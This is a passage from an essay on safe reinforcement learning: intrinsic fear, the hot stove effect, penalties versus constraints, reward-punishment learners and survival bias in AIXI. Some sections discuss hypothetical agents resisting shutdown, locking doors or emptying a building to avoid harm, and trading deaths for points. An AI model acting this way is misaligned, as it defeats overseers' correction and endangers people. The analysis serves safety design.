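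A second model did better. It kept a running value for each pair and measured every result against that value. The average result in a losing pair is −25 cents, so a result of zero counts as +25. This relief at avoiding a loss affected people's choices when the researchers later asked them to compare symbols from different pairs. Where people had also seen the results of the symbol they didn't choose, they tended to favour the one that lost money a quarter of the time, losing 12.5 cents per choice on average, over the one that won money a quarter of the time, which earned 12.5 cents on average.

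More recent brain imaging gives the effect some support in a larger group. *The Neural Basis of Avoidance Learning and Its Relation to Safety Processing* reports on 82 people who learned to avoid one threat while another remained unavoidable. The nucleus accumbens and orbitofrontal cortex, both associated with reward, were more active when people successfully avoided the threat than when they only learned that a signal was safe. Regions that process threat were more active early in learning than later. Two-factor theory would predict this order, though activity in a region cannot show that the region caused the learning.

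### Agents that forget their disasters

Unlike the rat that never stops jumping, a machine can forget what it learned to avoid. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) studies this problem in deep Q-networks, which use a neural network to estimate the value of each action. A table can keep each estimate in its own cell indefinitely, but a network produces every estimate from the same adjustable numbers, so training on new experience can change old estimates. Once the agent avoids disasters, they make up an ever smaller share of its training data. The network gradually loses the estimates that kept the agent safe, and the agent has the same kinds of accident again.

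An agent can learn to avoid a bad outcome and later stop avoiding it. In a game built to show this, the agent controls a player who stands on a hill and steps left or right, with some random slippage. The reward at each step is the player's height, between 0 and 1, and the game ends if the player goes over the edge. The agent quickly learned to stay on the hill. With more training it began always moving right, towards the higher rewards, and fell off.

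The game has no negative rewards, so the agent had learned to avoid the edge from forgone reward alone. Lipton and colleagues argue that a large penalty for falling wouldn't solve the problem, because the penalty would disappear from the agent's store of recent experience along with the falls. They imagine a self-driving car that has to hit pedestrians occasionally to remember to avoid them.

Their remedy, *intrinsic fear*, adds a second network that estimates the probability that a situation will lead to catastrophe within a set number of steps. After each catastrophe, the program puts the last few situations into a permanent danger store. It puts situations from safer stretches into another store, and trains the fear network on equal numbers from both. However rare disasters become, half of this network's training examples still come from the run-up to one. The Q-learning target then becomes

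$$r + \gamma \max_{a} Q(s',a) - \lambda F(s')$$

where $F$ is the estimated probability of catastrophe and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the fear. This also changes how far back the danger reaches. Under the ordinary rule, an avoidable fall doesn't lower the value of the steps before it. The fear term penalizes the agent for merely entering places from which it has previously gone on to fall.

On the hill, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 runs. The pole-balancing task was harder. When the fear network predicted only a few steps ahead, some agents did well but others kept failing, because the warning came five moves before the pole fell, too late for the cart to recover. Predicting 20 steps ahead worked better. The researchers also tried a simpler fix, showing the ordinary agent its past disasters more often, but it brought no improvement.

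Results on three Atari games were more mixed. In *Asteroids*, the fearful agent scored higher and had fewer catastrophes. In *Freeway*, where a chicken crosses a busy road, the ordinary agent scored nothing in a few thousand attempts, while the fearful one learned to cross. In *Seaquest*, the fearful agent earned more points but lost lives at about the same rate. Its fear was a penalty weighed against the points it earned, and Lipton and colleagues suspect that it found a way of playing in which extra points made up for the deaths.

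They also prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy enters the danger zone with a probability of at most $\epsilon$, an accurate fear network lowers the average reward by at most $\lambda\epsilon$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the fear. With the strength of 0.5 used for the Atari games and an $\epsilon$ of 1 per cent, the loss is at most 0.005. On the hill they used a strength of 40, so once $\epsilon$ reaches 2.5 per cent, the limit is as large as the greatest possible reward and guarantees nothing. The guarantee is therefore of little help for jobs that require working close to danger, like that of the robot barber they mention, which gets more reward for a closer shave.

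The fear network learns from labels, so someone has to decide what counts as a catastrophe. In these experiments, it was the loss of a life. It could also be a collision with a passer-by on the stairs, which made no difference to the delivery robot's reward. Intrinsic fear can therefore cover harm to others, but only after the harm has happened at least once and someone has recognized and labeled it.

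Later researchers have based the idea more closely on biology. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) also treats fear as a reward signal that the agent generates itself, and draws on how the brain recalls earlier encounters to judge how dangerous a new one is. Mahajan and Seymour (2026), in *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*, review proposals to store punishments separately so that later rewards, however large, cannot overwrite them.

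### The hot stove effect

A lasting memory of danger is a drawback if the danger was never real. In 2001, Denrell and March described the *hot stove effect*, in which a learner that gets a bad result stops trying whatever produced it, and so never finds out whether the result was typical. The name comes from Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and then avoided all stove lids, even cold ones.

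Suppose the robot's building has a lift with a one-in-ten chance of jamming each day. The lift gives a reward of 4 when it works and −6 when it jams, an average of 3 a day. The corridor always gives 1. The robot tries each once, then always picks the one with the better average so far. If the lift jams on the first day, its average is −6 and the robot never uses it again. The same happens if it first jams on the second day, when the average falls to −1, or on the third, when it falls to about 0.7, because both are below the corridor's 1. The chance of a jam within the first three days is $1 - 0.9^3$, or 27 per cent, so more than a quarter of such robots will permanently stop using the better route.

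Good luck has a less lasting effect, because a robot that overrates the lift will keep using it, and further use will correct the estimate. The lasting errors are therefore mostly ones that lead to avoidance. This doesn't depend on negative rewards, since adding 6 to every number would leave the robot's choices unchanged. Zorowitz and colleagues note that avoidance helps to maintain anxiety in people in the same way, because someone who stays away from a feared situation cannot learn that nothing bad would have happened.

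*On Avoidance Learning with Partial Observability* (Ameloot, 2016) presents A-learning, an extreme form of this designed for tasks in which the aim is to stop receiving danger signals altogether. The paper gives the example of a choice between an action that always earns 1 and another that earns 5 for 800 uses, then −10 for the next 800, and so on. A Q-learning agent with a fixed step size keeps changing its estimate of the second action indefinitely. A-learning permanently rules the action out at the first danger signal. It also rules out any action that can lead to a situation where every option is already ruled out. Ameloot proves that if a completely safe way of behaving exists, the algorithm will preserve it. But the guarantee assumes that the danger signals are accurate. If a faulty sensor raised one false alarm in the lift, the robot would never use the lift again.

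Forgetting and the hot stove effect arise under different conditions. An agent forgets a real danger when it keeps training and new experience can change its estimates of actions it no longer takes. The hot stove effect occurs when an agent keeps avoiding something safe because it never makes the new attempt that could correct its estimate. Storing the robot's estimates in a table protects it from forgetting but exposes it to the hot stove effect. If the robot uses a network whose estimates drift, it may return to the lift by accident, which is useful, but it may also return to the stairwell, where the danger is real.

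Deliberate experiments have the same problem. If the robot picks a route at random on one day in twenty, it will eventually discover that the lift is good, but it will also keep falling down the stairs. After one bad trip on each, its records don't let it tell the two apart.

One compromise is to let the strength of the fear vary. Mahajan and Seymour describe a model in which a separate fear system has more control when recent outcomes have been hard to predict, and less as the agent learns what to expect. This reduces harm early on, when the agent knows least, but slows learning about rewards. The approach also depends on the agent continuing to collect experience. If early fear keeps the robot out of the lift entirely, it gets no new results from the lift that could reduce the fear.

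## Must harm count as bad, or is "less good" enough?

Suppose a trip by the delivery robot can end in three ways. A quick delivery by the short cut is worth 10, and a slow one by the corridor is worth 4. A trip on which the robot injures a passer-by is worth −490, because the designers subtract a penalty of 500 from the usual 10. The robot injures someone on 1 per cent of trips by the short cut and never in the corridor. The short cut is then worth $0.99 \times 10 + 0.01 \times (-490) = 5$ on average, which beats the corridor's 4, so the robot takes it.

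Now add 490 to all three numbers, which makes them 500, 494 and 0. The short cut averages 495 and is still ahead of the corridor by 1. An injury no longer has a negative value, only a much lower one than a delivery, yet the robot behaves exactly as before. (Each trip counts once here, so the constant can't change anything by making runs longer or shorter.)

The robot needs to know how much better one outcome is than another, as well as their order. A quick delivery ranks above a slow one, and a slow one above an injury, whether the penalty for an injury is 50 or 50,000, but the robot should take the short cut at 50 and not at 50,000. It doesn't need a point at which outcomes turn from good to bad to make that choice.

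### Gradients of well-being

The philosopher David Pearce wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering. In *Life in the Far North*, an essay from his organisation BLTC Research, he proposes that people could one day live on "gradients" of well-being. They would feel better or worse as their situation changed, but the worst they ever felt would still be pleasant. Pearce quotes the same idea from David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779), in which a thirsty animal feels less pleasure instead of pain and goes looking for water.

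Pearce is answering an objection by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, who compares emotion to a compass and says a compass stuck on north is worthless. Pearce agrees that constant bliss would carry no information. But he points out that people with an unusually high baseline mood still enjoy some days more than others, and people with severe depression still find some days less terrible than others, so both groups can use the differences to guide what they do. This is good evidence that moods can guide people with different baselines, but weaker evidence that nobody needs pain, because cheerful people still feel pain when they touch a hot stove.

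Brian Tomasik, who writes about suffering in animals and possible digital minds, is less sure that the conversion would work. In an essay on his site Reducing Suffering, he quotes the computer scientist Len Schubert, who tried to imagine a robot that learns from positive reinforcement alone. If the robot gets pleasure from looking after an injured leg, it may injure itself to get that pleasure. If it gets pleasure from a narrow escape, it will look for danger. If it feels happier the safer it is, Schubert doubts that it would attend to an accidental injury.

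Positive rewards alone can produce the right behaviour if their sizes are well chosen. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 10 for each hour with a sound leg, 6 for an hour of nursing an injured leg and 2 for an hour of neglecting it. It then has no reason to get hurt, and it has a reason to look after itself if it does. Schubert's first two designs fail because they reward the response to danger but not an ordinary safe hour.

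Schubert also considers this solution but has a different worry. If moving the zero point doesn't change what the robot does, an injured robot will still yell for help, and its pain seems not to have gone away. Tomasik agrees, because he thinks feelings depend on how a mind functions, and adding a constant doesn't change that. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to abolish suffering by relabelling it, though Pearce proposes to change brains instead. The objection doesn't affect safety, because a robot that avoids the stairs does so regardless of what it feels.

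### Why animals have both

If differences between outcomes are enough for learning, it is odd that evolution produced both pleasure and pain. Tomasik offers explanations that he calls speculative, and says he remains confused. One is that it is easier for a body to make fire painful than to make everything except fire more pleasant, and easier to make food pleasant than to make everything except food unpleasant. He notes that hunger is a partial exception, because it makes nearly everything except eating uncomfortable.

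His other argument concerns nerve cells, which can't fire at a rate below zero. If a single group of cells signalled how well things were going, it would have to fire fairly fast all day so that it could slow down when something went wrong. Once it fell silent, it couldn't signal anything worse. Two groups of cells, one for pleasure and one for pain, can both stay quiet during the uneventful hours that make up most of an animal's life. A computer doesn't have this problem, because it can store −490 as easily as 0. If this is why animals have separate systems, it gives engineers no reason to copy them.

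Some experiments suggest that negative feedback is also better for teaching. Research that Tomasik quotes found that rats choosing between two options learned faster from punishment alone than from reward alone, and early studies on people found similar results. One explanation is that when there are only two options, "wrong" also identifies the right one, while "right" may confirm a choice the learner made for a mistaken reason. A study with four categories found no difference between the two kinds of feedback, as this explanation predicts. The advantage therefore seems to come from how much information the feedback gives in a particular task, not from its unpleasantness.

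Tomasik also discusses the idea that the zero point marks when an animal should change course. Pain may be a signal to do something different, and pleasure a signal that things are good enough to carry on. A maximiser has no such threshold, since it will leave a reward of 9 for a reward of 10 as readily as it leaves −1 for 0. Tomasik raises the difficulty that a patient who sits still for the dentist carries on without enjoying it. He replies that the patient still wishes to leave but is suppressing the wish.

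### Things to approach and things to avoid

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, thinks the answer depends on what a goal is. If a goal is a reward function, he sees little meaning in the distinction between positive and negative motivation, because it depends on where someone sets the zero. But some theories of the brain, such as predictive processing and active inference, treat a goal as a model of how the world could be. On that view the distinction is sharp, because an agent can use the model as something to move towards or away from.

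The delivery robot could have a model of a parcel on a desk and another of a person lying at the foot of the stairs. It can work out much of what to do next from the model of the parcel. The model of the injured person is compatible with almost any behaviour that doesn't hurt anyone, including driving in circles. Similarly, you can bring the robot to a particular spot in a large hall by putting one thing it approaches there. If you could only use things it avoids, you would have to surround the robot with them and close in.

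A defender of "less good" can answer that the probabilities of the robot's options must add up to one, so if training pushes it towards every option but most strongly towards the corridor, it will end up choosing the corridor. This is right if the robot tries every option often enough. In a large world, however, it will try only a tiny fraction of its options and must guess about the rest, and a shift in the rewards could change those guesses.

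Ngo's distinction is an argument about how minds might represent goals, and no experiment here tests it. A model to approach can also include safety, for example a parcel on the desk and everybody in the building unhurt. But if someone specifies only the parcel, nothing in that goal gives the robot a reason to avoid hurting people.

### Penalties and limits

Engineers have two main ways to put harm into an agent's objective. Let $R$ be the reward from a trip, and let the cost $C$ be 1 if the robot injures somebody and 0 if it doesn't. The penalty form subtracts the cost from the reward, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, and looks for the policy $\pi$ with the best result:

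$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}[C]$$

The constrained form keeps the two apart and sets a limit $d$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] \le d$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over everything that might happen. For longer tasks, Mahajan and Seymour write the constrained form using discounted sums of reward and cost over a whole run. This makes the task a *constrained Markov decision process*.

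The penalty of 500 did not stop the robot from using the short cut, because a 1 per cent chance of losing 500 is an average loss of only 5. A penalty of 700 would have stopped it, but only until somebody offered 20 for urgent parcels. Whatever the penalty, a large enough reward will lead the agent to accept the harm. By contrast, a limit of 0.1 per cent on the chance of injury per trip would rule out the short cut however much the parcel was worth.

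Mahajan and Seymour suggest that each form suits some harms, because an animal can make up for some with reward but should treat others, such as severe tissue damage, as limits it must not cross. Among harms to other people, reward might make up for a scuffed door frame but not for a broken hip. Limits also have practical drawbacks, since somebody has to measure the harm explicitly and choose the budget. The review also cites theoretical work in which stricter limits inevitably slow reward learning.

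Penalising an injury does nothing that treating it as "less good" could not, since adding 490 turned the penalised injury into an outcome worth 0. A limit on cost is different because it is measured from zero, which marks the absence of harm. If the designers add 1 to the cost of every trip, they must also raise the limit, or even a harmless trip will exceed it.

### Turning a limit into a price

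The two forms are closely related all the same. The standard link is a *Lagrange multiplier*, a weight that rises or falls until the limit is met:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = \mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[C] - d), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

The robot picks its policy to maximize $L$, while the program picks $\lambda$ to minimize it. If the robot injures people more often than the limit allows, the bracket is positive and the program can lower $L$ indefinitely by raising $\lambda$, so that policy can't be the solution. If the robot stays below the limit, the program minimizes $L$ by setting $\lambda = 0$. For any given $\lambda$, the robot faces an ordinary penalty for injuries.

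A fixed penalty can fail even if the designers set it to the right $\lambda$, as the robot's two routes show. The standard form limits the average risk over all trips, not the risk of each one, so a limit of 0.1 per cent lets the robot use the short cut on one trip in ten. If it uses the short cut on a fraction $p$ of its trips, its average reward is $4 + 6p$ and its injury rate is $0.01p$. The best permitted choice is $p = 0.1$, with an average reward of 4.6.

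With a fixed weight, the objective is

$$4 + 6p - \lambda \times 0.01p = 4 + p\,(6 - 0.01\lambda)$$

If $\lambda$ is below 600, the bracket is positive and the robot always takes the short cut, which causes ten times the permitted rate of injuries. If $\lambda$ is above 600, the robot never takes it. At exactly 600, every value of $p$ scores 4, so the score doesn't favor 0.1 over 1. No score for individual trips can fix this. The best policy within the limit mixes the two routes, because always taking the corridor earns less and always taking the short cut breaks the limit. But a mixture's score is an average of the two routes' scores, so it can never be higher than both.

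The multiplier gets round the problem by moving. A common rule raises $\lambda$ when there are too many injuries and lowers it when there are fewer than the limit allows:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{C} - d)\bigr)$$

Here $\hat{C}$ is the measured injury rate and $\eta$ is a step size. If $\eta = 1{,}000$ and the measurements are perfect, a round of trips on the short cut raises the weight by $1{,}000 \times (0.01 - 0.001) = 9$, and a round on the corridor lowers it by 1. Once the weight is near 600, the robot therefore spends about nine rounds on the corridor for every round on the short cut, and the average injury rate is 0.1 per cent.

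The value of 600 means that the robot gains 0.6 in reward for each extra 0.1 percentage points of risk that the designers allow. If the short cut's reward doubles to 20, this value rises to 1,600. A robot with a fixed weight of 700 will then go back to the stairs on every trip, while the limit needs no adjustment.

But on the one round in ten when it takes the short cut, the robot injures people on the stairs at ten times the permitted rate, even if its average meets the limit. Measurement is also imperfect. At 0.1 per cent, the robot makes a thousand trips for each expected injury, so a program that relies on counting injuries needs many of them before it can set the weight well. A limit on every trip avoids the averaging, but the robot then has to know the risk of a trip before it sets out.

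A limit also makes the robot indifferent to harm below it. If the designers allow an injury rate of 2 per cent, $\lambda$ falls to zero and the robot won't give up a reward of 0.01 to halve the injuries it causes. Someone set against hurting people would not reason that way. Designers can combine the limit with a penalty for every injury, so that the robot has a reason to reduce harm even when it is within the limit.

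### Learning reward and pain separately

Whether harm is a penalty or a limit, the agent has to predict it. Some researchers therefore give the agent a second learner that deals only with punishment. *Parallel Reward and Punishment Control in Humans and Robots* (Elfwing and Seymour, 2017) argues that the best-case predictions of ordinary Q-learning do not always lead to the safest behaviour. Its algorithm, MaxPain, learns what to do and what not to do in parallel, then combines the two.

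MaxPain splits each reward $r$ into a positive part, $\max(r, 0)$, and a negative part, $\min(r, 0)$. One learner predicts the positive part in the usual way, by assuming that the agent will take the best action next. The other predicts the negative part by assuming the worst action:

$$Q_-(s,a) \leftarrow Q_-(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\min(r,0) + \gamma \min_{a'} Q_-(s',a') - Q_-(s,a)\bigr]$$

In the robot's walk to the top step, the danger didn't spread back to the hallway because the robot could turn round. The second learner ignores that option, so it predicts a penalty for setting off from the hallway even if turning back would be easy. Elfwing and Seymour report that MaxPain explored more safely and learned better early on in a grid world and in a version of a well-known task in which an underpowered car must climb a hill.

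Wang and Uchibe (2024), in *Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy*, studied why the worst-case rule helps. Their method has a setting that varies smoothly from assuming the best next action, through averaging over all actions, to assuming the worst. In two small test worlds with no positive rewards, penalties spread effectively only on the worst-case side of the average. Wang and Uchibe also found that the pain learner has too few painful examples to learn from, because an agent that is good at avoiding pain fills its memory with painless experience. They gave each learner its own memory, which improved results in simulated mazes. Intrinsic fear used a similar solution to keep disasters from disappearing from memory.

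A more recent version, presented in *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Uchibe, 2026), lets the two learners influence each other. Wang and Uchibe tested it in three mazes on a simulated wheeled robot with a camera and a laser scanner. The robot received 5 points for reaching the goal and lost 0.5 for each collision. They compared four methods, with five training runs each. A standard deep Q-network took the longest routes and collided most. The earlier two-learner method cut collisions quickly, but its collision rate varied more in the hardest maze. The new version learned more slowly at first but ended with steadier collision rates and routes of competitive length.

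These results favour separate learners, though not decisively. One of the four methods used a single combined reward and valued each next situation by the average value of its actions. It was also much safer than the standard network, so part of the gain comes from dropping the best-case assumption rather than from separating the learners. Wang and Uchibe also tuned two settings of their new method for this study, while the rival methods kept the best settings from earlier work. Finally, every collision brought a penalty. A pain learner can spread that signal more effectively, but it can't learn to avoid hitting passers-by if doing so carries no penalty.

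In *Improving Robot Motor Learning with Negatively Valenced Reinforcement Signals*, Navarro-Guerrero, Lowe and Wermter (2017) gave a robot's neural network a pain-like signal as an input, alongside its other sensory information. The robot made smaller errors, learned shorter sequences of movements and received less of the pain signal. Punishment as engineers typically use it appeared to make the results worse on every measure. An agent's ability to detect harm as it happens may matter more than whether it loses points for it afterwards.

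### An agent that does nothing

Critics of anti-values object that an agent whose only aim is to avoid harm may do nothing, just as a robot with only the stairs to avoid can stay in the post room. Researchers have seen milder forms of this. *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes robots that received a penalty for hard impacts. To encourage them to touch things at all, the researchers partly offset the penalty with a reward for curiosity about it. The larger the offset, the more easily the robots learned the task and the harder they hit things.

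The clearest evidence comes from *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* (Mahajan, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which simulated an agent with a separate fear system. In a grid world, the goal was worth 1 and each painful square subtracted 0.1. A weight between 0 and 1 set how far fear, as opposed to ordinary learning, controlled the agent's actions. Raising the weight to 0.5 reduced the total pain over 1,000 attempts, though the agent took more steps to reach the goal. At 0.9 the agent no longer headed for the goal, and it accumulated more pain because an attempt ended only at the goal and it kept wandering into painful squares by accident.

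So too much fear made the agent less safe as well as less useful. Inaction can also harm others, as when a robot carrying a defibrillator stays in the post room while someone needs it.

Designers don't have to build an agent with only anti-values. Under a limit, the robot still maximises reward among the policies that stay within it, so it takes the corridor and earns 4. It stays put only if every useful policy breaks the limit. Designers could cause that by mistake if they set the limit at zero in a real building, where no route is perfectly safe. Another remedy, from Mahajan and colleagues, is to reduce the fear as the agent's predictions improve. Their agent with an adjustable weight was almost as safe as the one fixed at 0.5 and reached the goal in far fewer steps. Its weight settled at 0.42 rather than zero because one move in ten still went astray.

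Even moderate fear can make an agent learn less about its options. In another of their mazes, a reward of 0.1 lay on one side and a reward of 1 on the other, behind a painful patch that carried a penalty of at least 0.5. The two options were nearly equal after the researchers allowed for the delay, and an agent without fear went to both about equally often. As the researchers gave fear more weight, the agent learned less about the larger reward. That much caution is reasonable if the harm is a broken neck, but not if it is only a scratch.

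### An agent that removes the people

An agent can also reduce injuries to zero by making sure nobody is there to injure. If the robot can lock the stairwell door, locking it prevents every accident on the stairs. A more powerful agent with the same aim would have reason to empty the building.

Tomasik discusses an imaginary agent whose goal is to minimize the number of paperclips in the universe. Its score is minus the number of paperclips, so it is never above zero. Yet the agent would strongly resist being switched off, because the paperclips would still exist and it could no longer destroy them. For the agents with negative rewards that Martin and colleagues studied, by contrast, death was the best outcome because it stopped the losses. Like the paperclip agent, an agent whose goal was to minimize all injuries in the world would have a reason to keep running, even when people wanted to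 stop it.

One reply is to count only the harm the agent itself causes. The robot then has no reason to police the building, and if someone switches it off, it causes no further harm. But it still has an incentive to lock the door. A limit of 0.1 per cent holds the robot to an average of 4.6 when there are people on the stairs, whereas if it locks the door behind it, it can take the short cut every time, injure nobody and earn 10.

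The designers could add locked doors to the list of harms, but the robot might then use a barrier instead, or drive up and down until people chose another staircase. It seems more promising to make the robot also value people getting where they are going, so that it loses something when it keeps them off the stairs. This positive value would protect people from being treated as obstacles, while the anti-value would protect them from injury.

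The objection doesn't apply only to anti-values. A robot rewarded only for deliveries will also lock the door if people on the stairs slow it down.

### A minus sign in the wrong place

An agent that can recognise harm in order to avoid it can also use that ability to cause harm. MaxPain's punishment learner is a literal example. It looks for the worst prediction, so Wang and Uchibe describe the policy that follows from it as pain-seeking. The robot avoids pain only because the program flips the sign of the predictions before choosing an action, and without that step the same learner would steer the robot into walls.

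Getting the sign of the penalty wrong could do much more damage than leaving the penalty out. Without a penalty, the delivery robot takes the shortcut and injures somebody on 1 per cent of its trips. If the program adds 500 for an injury instead of subtracting it, a trip with an injury is worth 510, and a robot that can reliably hit somebody will do so on every trip.

Avoiding negative rewards does not protect against a mistake that reverses the whole scale. If the three outcomes are worth 500, 494 and 0, the reversal will make the robot seek the outcome worth 0, which is the injury. This happens because the injury is at one end of the scale.

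A limit is safer if a mistake turns the cost from $C$ into $-C$ throughout the program. The rule then requires $-C$ to be no more than 0.1 per cent, which is always true, so the limit has no effect and the robot ignores harm but doesn't seek it. A mistake in only part of the program can be worse. Suppose the part that trains the robot has the wrong sign, but the part that adjusts the multiplier still counts injuries correctly. As the robot causes more injuries, the multiplier rises, which further increases the robot's reward for each injury.

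Designers can cap the multiplier and add a separate program, independent of the rewards, that stops the robot when injuries pass a set number. They can also test the robot in simulation, where a full reversal should be obvious within a few trips. A partial reversal is harder to catch. If only the robot's left sensor is wired backwards, the robot will learn to be careful on its right, and a test in which everybody approaches from the right won't reveal the fault.

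## What does an agent that has met only good outcomes believe about danger?

Suppose the short cut past the stairs causes an accident on one trip in 1,000, and the delivery robot has made 1,000 trips without one. The robot has not been especially lucky. Each trip has a 0.999 chance of going well, so the chance of 1,000 good trips in a row is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37 per cent. A robot with this record has seen the same outcomes as a robot on a perfectly safe route.

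### What a clean record rules out

A clean record does rule out large risks. If the short cut caused an accident on 1 per cent of trips, only about 4 robots in 100,000 would get through 1,000 trips unharmed. Statisticians often draw the line at the accident rate $p$ that would leave a record of $n$ trips clean just 5 per cent of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

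This is the *rule of three*, which drug researchers use to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces it in the medical literature to 1975. For the robot, the limit is 0.3 per cent, three times the true rate.

The rule also applies to subgroups, where the limit is much looser. If the floor was wet on only 50 of the 1,000 trips, the record is consistent with an accident rate of up to 6 per cent on wet floors. If there has never been a fire drill, the record gives no limit for fire drills. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that anyone who reads "no serious adverse effects were seen" should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. If a robot cannot detect people, its record will be clean even if it has knocked some over.

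Agents with the same clean record can hold very different beliefs about the risk. One agent might estimate the risk as zero because the frequency it has observed is 0 in 1,000. Ordinary Q-learning does this in effect, because it bases its estimate for the short cut on the returns it has received, all of which were good.

Another agent might start with a *uniform prior*, which treats every accident rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely before the first trip. After $n$ trips without an accident, Bayes' rule gives an expected accident rate of $1/(n+2)$, here about 0.1 per cent. That happens to be right, but the agent would give the same estimate after the same number of trips on a perfectly safe route.

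A third agent might assign a probability of one half to the route being perfectly safe and spread the other half evenly over all possible accident rates. After 1,000 clean trips, it would expect an accident about once in a million trips. The three estimates differ only because the agents started with different assumptions.

To choose a route, the agent also needs to know how bad an accident would be. A quick delivery is worth 10 and a slow one 4, so the short cut gains the robot 6 per trip. At an estimated risk of 0.1 per cent, it should switch to the corridor only if the loss from an accident would exceed about 6,000. Trips without accidents don't show how large that loss would be, because they look the same whether an accident would mean a scratched wheel or a broken neck. The agent that estimates the risk as zero will take the short cut however large the loss would be.

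### Agents that survive real risks

An agent that survives an accident can correct its estimate of the danger afterwards, but if the accident would destroy the agent, its record will contain no such accidents for as long as it exists. Martin and colleagues showed that death can be the best or worst outcome for an agent that knows its environment, depending on the sign of the rewards. They also studied agents that have to learn about their environment.

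Martin and colleagues' main example is AIXI, an agent that starts by giving some probability to every environment in a vast class, including all those a computer could simulate. It gives simpler environments more probability, then updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. In some of the environments, the probabilities of everything the agent might observe next add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the chance that the agent dies.

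If the true environment is safe, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying shrinks to zero (Theorem 9). For a risky environment, Theorem 10 compares the truth with a safe twin, in which the chance of death is zero and the other probabilities are scaled up to sum to one. AIXI's belief in the risky environment, relative to its belief in the safe twin, never rises, and it falls each time the agent survives a real risk of death.

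For example, a robot might work in a building where it has a 1 per cent chance of being destroyed on every shift. At first, it considers it equally likely that it is in this building or in a safe one that looks the same. Each shift it survives multiplies the odds that it is in the dangerous building by 0.99.

| Shifts survived | Belief that the building is dangerous | Estimated risk on the next shift | True risk |
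|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 100 | 27% | 0.27% | 1% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 0.007% | 1% |

AIXI's estimated risk of death goes to zero in the long run even if the real risk does not (Theorem 11). The proof relies on the particular way AIXI favours simple environments, so it does not cover every Bayesian agent.

Martin and colleagues call this an *observation selection effect*. Only the robot's destruction could make the dangerous building look more likely, and the robot cannot learn from that. Someone who watched 100 robots for 100 shifts would see about 63 destroyed and would easily recognise the danger, but each of the 37 or so survivors would have a record of only safe shifts.

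The survivors' reasoning is correct. If half of a large group of robots worked in dangerous buildings and half in safe ones, about 27 per cent of those still running after 100 shifts would be in dangerous buildings, which matches the probability the survivors assign to being in one. But a robot in a dangerous building can only become more confident that the building is safe, so it can never learn of the danger from its own experience.

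An agent that avoids a risk stays uncertain about it. Martin and colleagues describe an environment where one action is always safe and the other, jumping off a cliff, is certain death. AIXI never jumps. It would therefore observe the same things whether the jump was deadly or safe, so its observations give it no reason to shift belief from one possibility to the other. It becomes sure that it will go on living, but it may still believe that it would die if it jumped.

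So an agent can fear a cliff without ever having fallen, if its initial beliefs include the possibility of a fatal fall. The hot stove effect preserves false fears in the same way, but this fear is justified and comes from the agent's initial beliefs instead of a bad experience. Martin and colleagues caution that practical agents may behave differently from AIXI.

### People and rare events

People usually survive their mistakes, but a short run of experience can mislead them too. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave 100 students choices between pairs of gambles. Half read the odds. The others saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see sample results before choosing one to play for real money.

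One pair offered a sure loss of 3 points or a 10 per cent chance of losing 32, an average loss of 3.2 points. The sure loss was chosen by 64 per cent of the students who had read the odds, but only 28 per cent of those who had learned from the buttons.

The students who pressed buttons typically drew only about seven results from each button. An event that happens one time in ten has a 48 per cent chance of never appearing in seven draws. In the gamble with the rare loss, all 12 students who saw the loss less often than its true rate chose to risk it, compared with 6 of the other 13. Recent results also had more influence, since the second half of a student's draws predicted the final choice better than the first half did.

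Hertwig and colleagues suggest that the same thing can lead doctors and parents to disagree about vaccination. A parent can read that a childhood vaccine causes seizures in about one child in 14,000, but few doctors have ever seen a case.

They concluded that people who learn from experience choose as if rare events were less likely than they are, and that such choices need their own theory. Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, disagreed. Prospect theory is a leading account of how people choose when they know the odds, and it holds that they give rare events too much weight. The theory matched only 27 per cent of the button-pressers' choices when Fox and Hadar applied it to the true odds, but 69 per cent when they used the frequencies each student had seen. They also repeated the experiment with 46 students and found that the students'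 estimates of the odds were close to the frequencies they had observed. On this reading, the students weighed the evidence in the usual way, but the evidence was unrepresentative.

A later review of more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people largely supports this explanation. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, found that small samples were the biggest cause of the difference, though some of it remained when sampling error was almost absent. Part of the rest may arise because people who read the odds know which events are possible, while people who sample may not, as Hadar and Fox (2009) argue in *Information asymmetry in decision from description versus decision from experience*. *Humans as intuitive classifiers* also presents evidence that merely mentioning a rare outcome makes people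 give it more weight.

If Fox and Hadar are right, better reasoning would not have helped the students much. A student who never saw the 32-point loss had no reason to suspect it existed. The same is true of a robot that has met only good outcomes, unless its designers have given it some idea of what an accident is.

### Learning a boundary from one side

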